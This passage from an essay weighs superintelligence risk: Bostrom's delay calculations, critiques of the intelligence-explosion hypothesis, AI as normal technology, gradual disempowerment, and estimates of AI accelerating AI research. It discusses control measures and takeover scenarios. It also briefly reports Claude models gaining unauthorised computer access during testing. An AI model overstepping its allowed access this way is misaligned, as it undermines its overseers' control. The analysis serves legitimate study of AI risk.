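Bostrom tries to calculate the harm of waiting. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day. He assumes that people alive now have 40 years left on average, and that a superintelligence could raise this to 1,400 by keeping everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If launching it carries a risk *x* of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy whenever (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, or when *x* is below about 97 per cent.

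This figure depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would fall to 33 per cent. The calculation also leaves out how people feel about such gambles. The same arithmetic would justify a deal that was certain to kill 95 per cent of humanity and gave the rest 1,400 years each, which almost everyone would refuse. Bostrom does examine versions in which people are averse to risk, and in those the best wait is somewhat longer.

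The more useful comparison is between launching superintelligence now and launching it later. Suppose that launching now has a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone, and that success would immediately end death from disease and ageing. The world has about 8.3 billion people, and 62 million die each year. Launching now gives 8.3 × 0.8 = 6.64 billion expected survivors. After a year's delay, 8.238 billion of today's people would still be alive to face whatever risk remained.

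| Risk after a year's delay | Expected survivors | Compared with launching now |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (no safety progress) | 6.59 billion | 50 million fewer |
| 19.8% | 6.61 billion | 33 million fewer |
| 19.4% | 6.64 billion | About the same |
| 19% | 6.67 billion | 33 million more |
| 15% | 7.00 billion | 362 million more |

So a year's delay is worthwhile if it removes more than about 0.6 percentage points of risk. The size of the risk matters less than how fast research reduces it. Even if the risk is 50 per cent, waiting a year gains nothing unless research during that year would reduce it.

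Bostrom extends this reasoning to find the best length of delay:

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

Here *p* is the risk today, *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If a 20 per cent risk falls by a tenth of its value each year, the best delay is about eight months. But a pessimist can use the same formula to defend a long halt, because if the risk is 95 per cent and falls by only a fiftieth of its value each year, the best delay is about 28 years.

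The formula also overstates the harm of short delays. Bostrom turns 40 years of remaining life into a constant death rate of 2.5 per cent a year, but about 62 million of the world's 8.3 billion people die each year, which is only about 0.75 per cent. Most people alive today are not close to dying and could wait a while at little risk. With the real death rate, the 20 per cent risk in the first example would justify waiting several years instead of eight months.

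All these figures count only people who are alive now. If future generations matter too, extinction would be vastly worse, while a short delay would do those generations almost no harm. Bostrom acknowledges that very long delays can then be best, and leaves that analysis for later work. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in the present circumstances. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) found that even for humanity as a whole, a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble. It also found that selfish people who valued their own survival should accept more risk, which is worrying if they make the decision.

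Delay could also add risk. If a careful project with a 20 per cent chance of disaster pauses for a year, and a careless rival launches at 30 per cent, the pause has raised the risk by ten percentage points, and people have died in the meantime whom an earlier launch might have saved. Bostrom also warns that work might move into secret or military programmes during a pause, or that computers and algorithms might keep improving, causing a sudden jump in AI capability when the pause ends. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accordingly argues that a halt must cover every relevant company and government.

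Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks the strongest reason to keep training much smarter models quickly is that people will need them to defend against other AI. He adds that this must not become "an excuse for recklessness" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that Pachocki hopes the industry slows down.

Bostrom prefers to move quickly until the technology exists and then pause for months or a few years before using it widely. He expects safety research to go fastest during that pause, because researchers could test the real system. This plan conflicts with Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, which implies that the system would be dangerous as soon as it exists. A commenter on Christiano's statement likewise says that most of the risk comes from training a model and running it inside the company, before any release.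 The safety of Bostrom's pause would therefore depend on how well the system was confined while researchers studied it.

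## The case against the singularity hypothesis

People who want to halt superintelligence, confine it or give it good goals all assume that AI could far exceed human ability, and many expect this to happen quickly. Thorstad has made the most careful argument against such rapid growth. He grants, for the sake of argument, that machines may come close to our general intelligence, but he denies that their intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate until they were orders of magnitude more intelligent than we are.

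An intelligence explosion would require extremely fast growth. At 2 per cent a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold. Even if it doubled every two years, it would take twenty. Many accounts of an intelligence explosion therefore use hyperbolic growth, in which a quantity approaches infinity at a finite date. Forecasters have wrongly extrapolated this kind of growth before. World population rose so steeply in the twentieth century that a 1960 model projected it would become infinite by 2026. The projection Thorstad cites has it levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100.

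### Five reasons for doubt

Thorstad first argues that the burden of proof is on those who predict an explosion. Growth this fast for this long would be very unusual, so we should think it unlikely until someone gives us strong evidence for it. This is a sound rule about belief, but it leaves open how unlikely an explosion was to start with, and forecasters have sometimes been much too sceptical about AI. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams 2026) reports that in a 2022 tournament, forecasters with excellent records gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. An AI achieved this in July 2025. The rule also doesn't settle what to do, because someone who gives an explosion a one in twenty chance can disbelieve in it and still want governments to prepare.

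Good ideas also get harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond, where people catch the easy fish first and the ones left are deeper and warier. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty approved drugs. By the 2000s, the same amount produced fewer than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, but the productivity of chip research fell by a factor of eighteen, so the industry needed far more money and people. Replacing human researchers with AI would not make the remaining ideas easier to find.

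Even if ideas get steadily harder to find, progress can speed up as long as research effort grows faster than the difficulty. The chip industry got about 21 doublings while its research effort rose eighteenfold, so each doubling took only about 14 per cent more effort than the one before. If the chips had done the research themselves, and each doubling had also doubled the research effort, the next one would have come in a little over half the time. This matters for AI because, unlike chips, it increasingly does research.

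Thorstad takes his argument about bottlenecks from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues. If an AI could speed up nine tenths of the work in an algorithm without limit, but not the last tenth, the whole would run at most ten times as fast. Speeding up the nine tenths a hundredfold would already make the whole 9.2 times as fast, so speeding them up further would add little. Thorstad expects such bottlenecks in mining, chip factories and power supply, and perhaps in software if today's algorithms are already close to the best possible. He says in one place that a single bottleneck would slow an explosion and in another that it would halt one, but only the first claim follows from the argument. AI research that ran ten times as fast would fit a decade of progress into a year, which many people would call an explosion.

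Physical limits will eventually stop any growth process. Transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom, chips overheat if engineers push too much energy through them, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. But this is reassuring only if the limits lie near the human level, and Thorstad gives no reason to think they do. A large data centre uses millions of times as much power as a human brain, which runs on about 20 watts.

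His remaining argument is that computing power and intelligence are only weakly linked. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times as intelligent. In chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and the modelling of oil reservoirs, researchers found that exponential growth in computing power had brought only linear improvement. If that pattern holds, exponential growth in intelligence would require computing power to grow faster than exponentially.

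The strength of this objection depends on the scale used. Chess and Go ratings use the Elo system, in which every extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds against the same opponent by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds. Thorstad also invited defenders of the hypothesis to name a measure that shows consistent exponential growth, and said that nobody had. One candidate now comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It estimates the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model can complete half the time. Williams reports that this length has doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and every three or four months since 2024. However, a task that takes a person twice as long may not need twice the intelligence, and developers increased their computing power enormously over the same years.

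### The objections to Chalmers and Bostrom

Chalmers supports his proportionality thesis, that design ability keeps pace with intelligence, mainly with the example of Turing and the computer. Thorstad objects that this is one observation from the start of computing, when easy ideas were still available. Sceptics can accept that growth was fast then but doubt that it would stay fast through many rounds of self-improvement. Relying on this example also confuses intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries were presumably more intelligent than he was but far worse at designing computers.

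A defender of Chalmers now has better evidence than Turing. According to Williams, METR found that Anthropic's models had been improving on benchmarks at nearly twice their previous rate since October 2025, and that AI itself probably accounted for most of the current acceleration. AI is therefore helping to build better AI, so the complaint about confusing two abilities has much less force, but the complaint about generalising from one observation still applies. A year of acceleration shows that AI can speed up its own improvement, but it tells us little about what would happen in the tenth or fiftieth round of that process.

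Bostrom's case rests on low recalcitrance, or little resistance to improvement. Thorstad thinks much of this case describes developments that probably will happen, such as AI reading more and running on better hardware, but would not cause an intelligence explosion. He notes that humanity already has the Library of Congress, and that it has improved our abilities only to a limited extent. He thinks other parts of the case merely restate the hypothesis as a hope, such as the suggestion that AI might be one clever idea away from superintelligence.

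Thorstad also accuses Bostrom of misreading history. Bostrom's illustration of a very fast explosion assumed that steady effort would double intelligence every 18 months, a rate he called roughly in line with Moore's law (the regular doubling of transistor counts) plus better software. Thorstad replies that the effort behind Moore's law was far from steady, and that doubling the number of transistors did not double intelligence. He concludes that hardware has become harder to improve.

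This conclusion doesn't follow under Bostrom's definition of recalcitrance as the effort needed for each extra unit of ability. Each doubling adds twice as many transistors as the one before, for about 14 per cent more effort, so the effort per added transistor fell by over 40 per cent each time. The chip record supports Thorstad only when combined with his point that intelligence rises far more slowly than transistor counts. If every doubling adds the same amount of intelligence, each increase takes more effort than the last.

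These readings lead to very different results. Suppose a system improves itself, its design effort is proportional to its ability, and its ability would double in a year at the initial rate of improvement.

| As ability rises, recalcitrance... | Time to become a thousand times as capable |
|---|---|
| falls in proportion (Bostrom's illustration) | 1 year |
| stays the same | 7 years |
| rises with the square root of ability | 61 years |
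| rises in proportion | 999 years |

Bostrom gives no good reason to expect the top row, but Thorstad's evidence, which comes mostly from chips, drugs and crops, doesn't establish the lower rows either. Thorstad has shown that confidence in an explosion is unjustified, but he hasn't shown that the hypothesis is false. He also argues against a very strong version of it. An AI could greatly exceed people in virtually every domain, and be very hard to control, without being a thousand times as intelligent.

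### The argument from the record

Other sceptics rely less on theory. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) wrote that sixty years after Good's paper, nobody had seen sustained, open-ended self-improvement in a machine. Humans had conceived every major design advance, and self-improvement experiments had produced modest gains for a cycle or two before levelling off. He also wrote that as annual spending on AI research and development rose from 52 billion dollars to a projected 250 billion, the yearly gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025.

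The comparison is misleading because nobody can score above 100 per cent on MMLU, so gains had to shrink as models approached the top. His chart of smooth progress has a worse flaw. He calculated the line from growth in computing power and a known formula relating that power to a model's errors. He did not plot measured results, so the line could not show a sudden acceleration even if there were one.

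Part of El Louadi's case is also out of date. He listed self-improvement as something nobody had observed at all, but the speed-up that METR found at Anthropic began the month before he finished writing. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how its models went from producing short snippets, which staff copied into text editors, to writing and editing entire files. This is not yet the autonomous loop that Good described.

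In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport (2026) says that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence, that making language models bigger won't be nearly enough, and that the laboratories are still many innovations away. Two days earlier, Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI says it cracked one of math’s grand challenges*, had reported on an AI solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. This doesn't refute Newport, since a system can be superb at mathematics and mediocre at much else, but it does make it harder to judge how far away superintelligence is. Williams, who is broadly sympathetic to the sceptics, concludes that their best arguments show at most that enthusiasts are wrong about the speed and scale of progress, not its direction.

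### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the speed of laboratory progress matters much less than either side supposes. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades and under human control. Companies must turn a new method into products, people must adopt them, and organisations must change how they work to use them well. Factory owners gained little from electricity for nearly forty years, until they redesigned their buildings around production lines.

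On this view, the important property is power, the ability to change one's environment. Human brains have hardly changed since prehistory, yet people can now alter the planet's climate because they have better tools and more knowledge. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as another such tool, so they deny that it will be more intelligent, in any useful sense, than people working with AI. They accept that chess is an exception, because a person can do little better than defer to the machine, but they think few real tasks resemble it. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting elections or at persuading others to act against their own interests. The prediction about persuasion matters because a system that could talk its overseers into anything would defeat many of the controls Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

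Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that self-improvement would make little difference. Many of the limits on an AI's power "are (and should be) external" to it, they say, so it cannot remove them by redesigning itself. The "should be" matters because some of these limits are rules rather than facts about the world, and rules will hold only if people choose to keep them.

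Narayanan updated the argument in his keynote *What will be left for us to work on?* (July 2026). He argues that AI that builds its own successor, humanlike AI, economically transformative AI and superintelligence are distinct, and that none implies another. An AI might redesign itself overnight, but testing a new medical treatment often takes 10 to 15 years, and no intelligence could forecast the weather precisely a year ahead. He also reports that the accuracy of leading models rose sharply over about two years, while their reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. A company can safely hand work to an agent that always succeeds at the same 70 per cent of tasks, but not to one that fails unpredictably 30 per cent of the time.

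Narayanan said in the keynote that language models seemed to be nowhere close to the "Eureka moments" of great scientists, with a few possible exceptions in narrow areas of mathematics. That claim now looks weak, because within four months AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem and helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. He could fairly answer that he expected AI to do best at work that a computer can check, which includes proofs. The results don't refute his main argument, because it concerns what happens after a model gains a capability.

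### Capability control as routine safety work

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, capability control is a branch of safety engineering, and nobody will have to contain a system far more intelligent than the people overseeing it. They doubt that safety can be left to the model's own values. They think having a person approve every action is no better, because the person ends up approving actions without checking them or the company loses out to a faster, less careful rival. They prefer methods that engineers already use elsewhere. A bank, for example, could let an AI agent see only the accounts it needs, make its transfers reversible for a day, stop it automatically when losses pass a threshold, and audit it every few months. They expect this kind of supervision to make up a growing share of human work.

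The Knight First Amendment Institute essay also expects companies to want controls on AI, because badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be profitable. Waymo, a self-driving car company known for caution, has done much better than its more aggressive rival Cruise, which lost its licence. The essay concedes that social media went differently, because social harms are much harder to trace to a product than crashes are.

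Their view also changes which limits look useful. With few exceptions, they oppose removing dangerous abilities from models or restricting who may build models. Defenders need many of the same abilities as attackers, and if everyone relies on a handful of models, one flaw can affect everyone. They would presumably have similar objections to filtering dangerous knowledge out of training data. They prefer screening orders for dangerous materials and strengthening computer security, which helps whether the attacker is a person or an AI.

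AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that control is enough without alignment. Events in 2026 give these critics some support. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that a system that followed its instructions too literally would fail in low-stakes trials, long before anyone trusted it with serious work. They also hold that risks arise in deployment, not development. But the Claude models that gained unauthorised access to real computers in pursuit of a narrow task were already highly capable, and did so during testing. The damage was limited, as one might expect with a normal technology, but routine controls evidently have to begin inside the laboratory.

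### Existential risk without a singularity

Slower growth would remove the best-known route to catastrophe, in which one system quickly outclasses everyone and takes over. Thorstad says that anyone who still expects an existential catastrophe must then explain how AI could come to dominate the world when rivals and governments have time to react, and how systems without vast superiority could do enough damage. He notes that even the deliberate use of every nuclear weapon would probably fall far short of an existential catastrophe. Those who expect one must also explain why people should act now against a distant threat, although this has become easier as AI has improved.

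In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued that people could lose their influence over society through a long series of individually sensible decisions, without any AI seizing power. Economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they depend on people. Firms need workers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI could do all this work better and more cheaply, each organisation would have a good reason to replace its people, even if none of them wanted the overall result. A state that got its revenue from AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens, and the companies could use their wealth to shape its laws. People might then lack the power to reverse these changes. If their loss of influence were permanent, it would be an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense even if everyone survived.

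Countries that rely on oil revenue give a rough idea of the danger. Many of their governments largely ignore their citizens because they don't need their taxes. But Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil and has kept them, so the outcome isn't inevitable.

Narayanan's keynote provides evidence against the first step, in which AI replaces people. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, predicted a decade ago that radiologists would be basically extinct within five years, but employment in radiology has grown. The number of human translators has stayed roughly stable, although AI almost matched them nearly ten years ago. If AI mostly makes people more productive, institutions will still need them. However, the AI in these examples does part of a job, and Kulveit and colleagues worry about AI that can do all of it.

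The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls a sudden takeover a decisive risk and contrasts it with accumulative risk, in which smaller harms build up. Cyberattacks, disinformation and weakened political institutions might each be survivable, but together they could leave a society unable to cope with the next shock. Narayanan and Kapoor also worry about inequality, surveillance and the concentration of power, but think such harms are unlikely to be existential. El Louadi goes further and says that talk of superintelligence distracts the public from the power a few companies already hold. Accumulative risk would be existential only if the damage built up faster than people could repair it and then became permanent. Slow change gives people more time to repair the damage, but that helps only if they keep enough power to do so.

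Confinement, stunting and tripwires would do little about gradual disempowerment, because every AI involved might be doing what its owner wanted. Making each system more obedient could even speed it up by making people easier to replace. The useful limits would govern which decisions institutions may hand over to AI, whether people can take those decisions back, and who receives the income. Narayanan comes close to this position when he says that a future in which AI owns and runs companies would already be catastrophic for human dignity and democratic government, whether or not the AI was aligned.

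Some controls would reduce one danger but increase another. For example, keeping the most powerful models in a few closely guarded laboratories would make a sudden takeover easier to prevent, but it would also give those laboratories, and the governments that supervise them, more power over everyone else.

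## Does AI research speed up when AI does it?

When AI can do research, each improvement to it adds research capacity. An intelligence explosion requires that capacity to grow faster than new discoveries get harder to make, a difficulty Thorstad compares to catching the remaining fish in a pond. There is now fairly good evidence that AI is speeding up AI research. It is much less certain that research would keep accelerating once AI did all of it, and published estimates are consistent with either outcome.

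### Three kinds of growth

Many models of the feedback loop come down to one equation. Let A be an AI system's ability, and suppose that the speed at which A rises depends only on A:

dA/dt = kAᵖ

The left-hand side is the rate of improvement, and k sets the general pace. The exponent p determines how much a rise in ability speeds up further improvement. At p = 1, a system twice as able improves twice as fast. At p = 0.5 it improves about 1.4 times as fast, and at p = 1.5 about 2.8 times.

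If A starts at 1 and k is 1, ability at time t is (1 + t/2)² for p = 0.5, eᵗ for p = 1, and 1/(1 − t/2)² for p = 1.5.

| Time | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.21 | 1.22 | 1.23 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 1.8 | 3.6 | 6.0 | 100 |
| 1.98 | 4.0 | 7.2 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 4 | 7.4 | infinite |

The middle column shows ordinary exponential growth, like compound interest. The equation reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if the exponent is above 1. But the three curves are almost identical at the start, so it would be hard to distinguish them with rough early measurements.

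Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field expects a real system to reach infinite ability. People who use models that predict this mean that the curve might fit for a while, perhaps over a huge range of ability, before some limit applies.

### Returns to research

Fully automated research doesn't exist yet, so nobody can observe p for it directly. Researchers instead estimate the returns to research, r, which is how many times AI efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. People have been doing AI research for decades, so there are at least some data for estimating r.

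Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, explains the idea with a toy model. One AI writes one research paper a month. Two papers double its efficiency, so the same computers can then run two AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two AIs need three months to write them. If the one after that takes eighteen papers, four AIs need four and a half months, so progress continues but slows down.

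If the second doubling instead takes only three papers, two AIs finish them in a month and a half, the next doubling takes just over a month, and infinitely many doublings fit within eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both versions. The tipping point, r = 1, comes when each doubling takes exactly twice as much research as the last, so the extra AIs only keep the doubling time constant.

If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, and twice as many AIs get twice as much done, the two quantities are related like this:

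p = 2 − 1/r

An r of 2 gives p = 1.5, an r of 1 gives p = 1, and an r of two thirds gives p = 0.5. The thresholds for r and p therefore both lie at 1, although the two numbers differ everywhere else. (Ord uses the letter r for the exponent that is called p here.)

The thresholds still coincide if researchers get in one another's way. Economists write the exponent as p = 1 + λ − β, where λ measures how much adding researchers helps and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. In the same notation, r = λ/β, so both r and p exceed 1 exactly when λ is larger than β. Bostrom's ratio of optimisation power to recalcitrance contains the same two forces, but λ and β are easier to estimate from records of past research.

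### How long each round takes

The growth equation treats improvement as continuous, with each small gain immediately contributing to the next. In practice, a developer trains a model, the model helps build its successor, and the successor cannot help until it finishes training. Ord argues that the length of each round, or generation time, matters more than most growth models assume.

Suppose that every round takes a year, and that the first doubles the system's ability, the second multiplies it by 4, the third by 16 and the fourth by 256. After four years, the system is 32,768 times as able. Its average doubling time has fallen from twelve months in the first year to about six weeks in the fourth. Yet its ability remains finite at every date, because only a finite number of rounds can take place before then and each adds a finite amount.

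A true mathematical singularity therefore requires the rounds to shrink towards zero fast enough. If they take 12 months, then 6, then 4, then 3 (12 divided by the number of the round), their total length grows without limit and there is no singularity. If they take 12 months, then 3, then 1⅓ (12 divided by the square of the number), infinitely many rounds fit into just under 20 months, and the system would reach infinity even if each round added the same small amount. Ord proves that the lengths of the rounds must add up to a finite total and the gains to an infinite one, so huge gains cannot compensate for rounds that shrink too slowly.

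His main example, which the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985, has the same arithmetic as Chalmers's speed explosion. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the next takes one year, the next half a year and so on, speed becomes infinite after four years.

If instead no doubling can take less than three months, the computers double in speed five times in the first four years, making them 32 times as fast as at the start. From then on, their speed doubles every three months, a sixteenfold rise each year. They are 512 times as fast after five years and about 8,000 times as fast after six. At the original pace of one doubling every two years, they would be only 8 times as fast after six years.

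Ord thinks there is very likely some floor on how long each round of improvement takes. An AI can rewrite the software tools around it in seconds, but it would soon run out of improvements if the model itself stayed the same. Better pretraining, the first stage, when a model learns from huge amounts of text, takes months. Developing a replacement for the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades. He therefore describes an explosion in which growth starts at a human pace, accelerates as AI takes over more of the work, settles into a much faster exponential and finally levels off.

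This makes a singularity in the mathematical sense less likely, but Ord points out that even a constant speed-up could be dangerous.

### What the estimates of r rest on

Eth and Davidson collected estimates of r from several kinds of software. Most came from the research group Epoch AI, which compared gains in efficiency with growth in research effort.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
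| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming, a method for finding the best plan under constraints | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (how little data a system needs) | 1.6 |
| Programs that solve logical satisfiability problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

Of these, Forethought considers image recognition the most relevant to leading AI systems. Its efficiency doubled about every nine months between 2012 and 2022, but the estimate of r ranges from 0.8 to 2.4, which includes both a slowdown and an explosion. The estimate measures effort only by the number of researchers in the field, who may have become better or worse on average. The data also measure training efficiency, whereas the toy model depends on the efficiency of running a system.

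Eth and Davidson's figure for algorithms in general is even rougher, and they advise treating it with particular caution. They divide a typical efficiency gain of 28 per cent a year by growth of about 7 per cent a year in programming jobs and computer science degrees.

They then raise their estimate for AI, perhaps by a factor of up to two because improvements to training combine with later improvements such as fine-tuning, and perhaps by another factor of two because efficiency figures don't capture new abilities. This gives a best guess of 1 to 4. They lower it to between 0.5 and 2 for an explosion in software alone, because past researchers had ever more computing power. These adjustments are reasonable, but each is about as large as the difference between a slowdown and an explosion, so the final range depends at least as much on judgement as on data.

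For comparison, the chip record that Thorstad cites, with about 21 doublings for an eighteenfold rise in effort, implies an r of about 5.

Values of r from 0.5 to 2 lead to very different futures. Eth and Davidson think AI software efficiency was doubling about every six months when they wrote, and that full automation might cut this to a month or two. The table assumes that the first doubling after full automation takes one month and that r stays constant after that.

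| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Efficiency after one year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Takes twice as long | 13 times |
| 0.7 | Takes 35% longer | About 46 times |
| 1 | Takes the same time | 4,096 times |
| 2 | Takes 29% less time | Infinite after 3.4 months |

The bottom row can't literally happen, because r must fall as software approaches the best that a given set of computers can run. But even the rows for a slowdown show a great deal of progress. An r of 0.7 would produce a thirtyfold gain in a bit under a year, which Forethought compares with the recent yearly improvement in leading systems from software, hardware and spending combined. That gain would start from AI that could already do all of a laboratory's research. A "fizzle" could still leave regulators and safety researchers badly behind.

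### Does the loop need more computers?

AI researchers need computers to test their ideas. Automation could multiply the workforce by thousands while the number of computers stayed the same. If experiments are the bottleneck, most of the new researchers would be waiting for computer time.

In a simple model, labour and computing power for experiments count equally, so quadrupling labour alone only doubles output. With a fixed stock of computers, this halves r, which would turn Forethought's range of 1 to 4 into 0.5 to 2. Eth and Davidson made a cut of the same size.

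The calculation assumes that a fixed stock of computers means a fixed number of experiments. If better software halves the computing power needed for each experiment, the same machines can run twice as many. Computing power for research then in effect rises along with labour, and r might not fall at all. The dispute is mostly about whether useful experiments need less computing power as AI gets more efficient, or whether researchers always need to test ideas at close to full size.

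Some evidence suggests that small experiments can show how much larger systems will behave. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from systems trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. AI systems doing research might also choose experiments more carefully, find bugs before a run starts and stop it as soon as the result is clear. They could spend more time on prompting and fine-tuning, which need relatively little computing power.

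However, some methods hardly help small models but greatly help large ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example of a design that makes small training runs 1.1 times as efficient and very large ones 4 times as efficient. Researchers limited to small runs might discard it. If many past discoveries were of this kind, they depended on growing computing power, and new ones would become rarer once that growth stopped.

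Davidson accepts that this counts against an explosion in software alone, but he expects the effect to be small because he guesses that companies measure their progress every few months. Computing power grows relatively little in that time, so it can explain only a little of the measured gain, whereas a comparison over ten years would be much more misleading. Whether he is right depends on how companies measure their progress internally, which they mostly don't disclose.

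Training time is another possible bottleneck. Forethought suggests that developers could use some of each efficiency gain to shorten the next training run. If training became 30 times as efficient, for example, they could finish in a third of the time and still have a tenfold gain for a more powerful model. Eth and Davidson argue that if each run is somewhat shorter than the last, training time could eventually approach zero. By Ord's result, however, runs that take 12, 6, 4 and 3 months also approach zero, but too slowly for a singularity. In practice, training runs would probably reach a minimum length long before this distinction mattered.

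### The speed-up at Anthropic

The first direct evidence of the loop is a rapid rise in the share of research that AI does. According to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a September 2026 paper by Alan Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reported in August that AI was completing 26 per cent of the company's internal research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1 per cent five months earlier. OpenAI reported in September that its systems routinely completed research tasks that would take its staff days.

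The co-authors include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They think automation could compress years of AI progress into months or less. They point out that only thousands of people now work on the most advanced AI, and that automation could add the equivalent of millions. They call the evidence for this preliminary but want governments to prepare anyway.

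The rise in AI's share of the work from 1 to 26 per cent is remarkable, but it doesn't measure how much faster research runs. If AI did 26 per cent of the work instantly and left the rest unchanged, research would run about 1.35 times as fast. For a larger effect, AI would also have to speed up the work that people still direct closely.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic's models were improving at roughly twice their previous rate. METR's staff spent 11 weeks on the investigation, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). They examined internal performance data, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. They are confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models does not explain the change. They tentatively estimate that AI assistance accounts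 for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

The headline figure is uncertain. Lorica reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check whether AI caused the faster progress.

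In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works out what a doubling of the overall pace of AI progress would imply for software. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. AI capability depends on software and training compute, and only software sped up, so software progress must have more than doubled for overall progress to double. If software used to account for half of all progress, it must now be improving three times as fast. If it accounted for two thirds, it must be improving two and a half times as fast.

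To allow for uncertainty, Cotra uses a speed-up of 2 to 3 times. She assumes, as in the simple model above, that labour and computing power for experiments matter about equally, so the effective amount of labour must have risen by the square of the speed-up, or between 4 and 9 times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so she arrives at a rough figure of 10, as if each researcher did ten days' work in a day.

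This figure depends heavily on the assumption that labour counts for half of research output. If labour counted for two thirds, a software speed-up of 2 to 3 times would need only about 3 to 5 times as much labour. If it counted for one third, the speed-up would need 8 to 27 times as much. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about 12 times, which fits Cotra's estimate surprisingly well, but people are poor judges of their own speed-up. In an earlier review, METR (2026) criticised an Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and its framing, and noted that it had struggled to get well-calibrated answers to similar questions in its own research.

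Other measures of output can mislead too. Anthropic reported in 2026 that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that, on standard economic assumptions, this implies that coding agents alone make individual researchers more than twice as productive, which is a large effect but much smaller than eightfold.

According to the subtitle of Cotra's essay, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. But her reasoning also shows how much limited computing power and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas slow progress. If ten times as much labour only doubles the pace, these limits are offsetting most of the gain from the added labour.

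### Another explanation

AI assistance may not be the main cause of Anthropic's speed-up. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, began to rise 90 per cent faster in April 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. Around then, developers began to build reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. AI agents were still far too weak to have done much of the research.

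*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a long-running discussion thread, later pointed out that the 2024 acceleration was really an acceleration at OpenAI. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled. Each company sped up once, and Anthropic might simply have got the same benefit from reinforcement learning a year or so after OpenAI.

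METR's findings are partly compatible with nostalgebraist's explanation. Its researchers think that factors other than AI assistance probably played a larger role in late 2025, and that AI explains most of the remaining acceleration. Their judgement deserves more weight because they had seen the internal evidence and nostalgebraist had not, but the public record alone doesn't rule out his explanation. Under his explanation, a late benefit from a new training method should raise the pace only once, whereas a strengthening feedback loop should raise it again.

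Ramez Naam, a futurist who foresaw the rise of cheap solar power and batteries, takes the sceptical side in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026). Both technologies improved quickly for decades without improving themselves. His essay appeared in September, before METR's assessment and before OpenAI published figures that seemed to show an even sharper acceleration.

### OpenAI's loss curve

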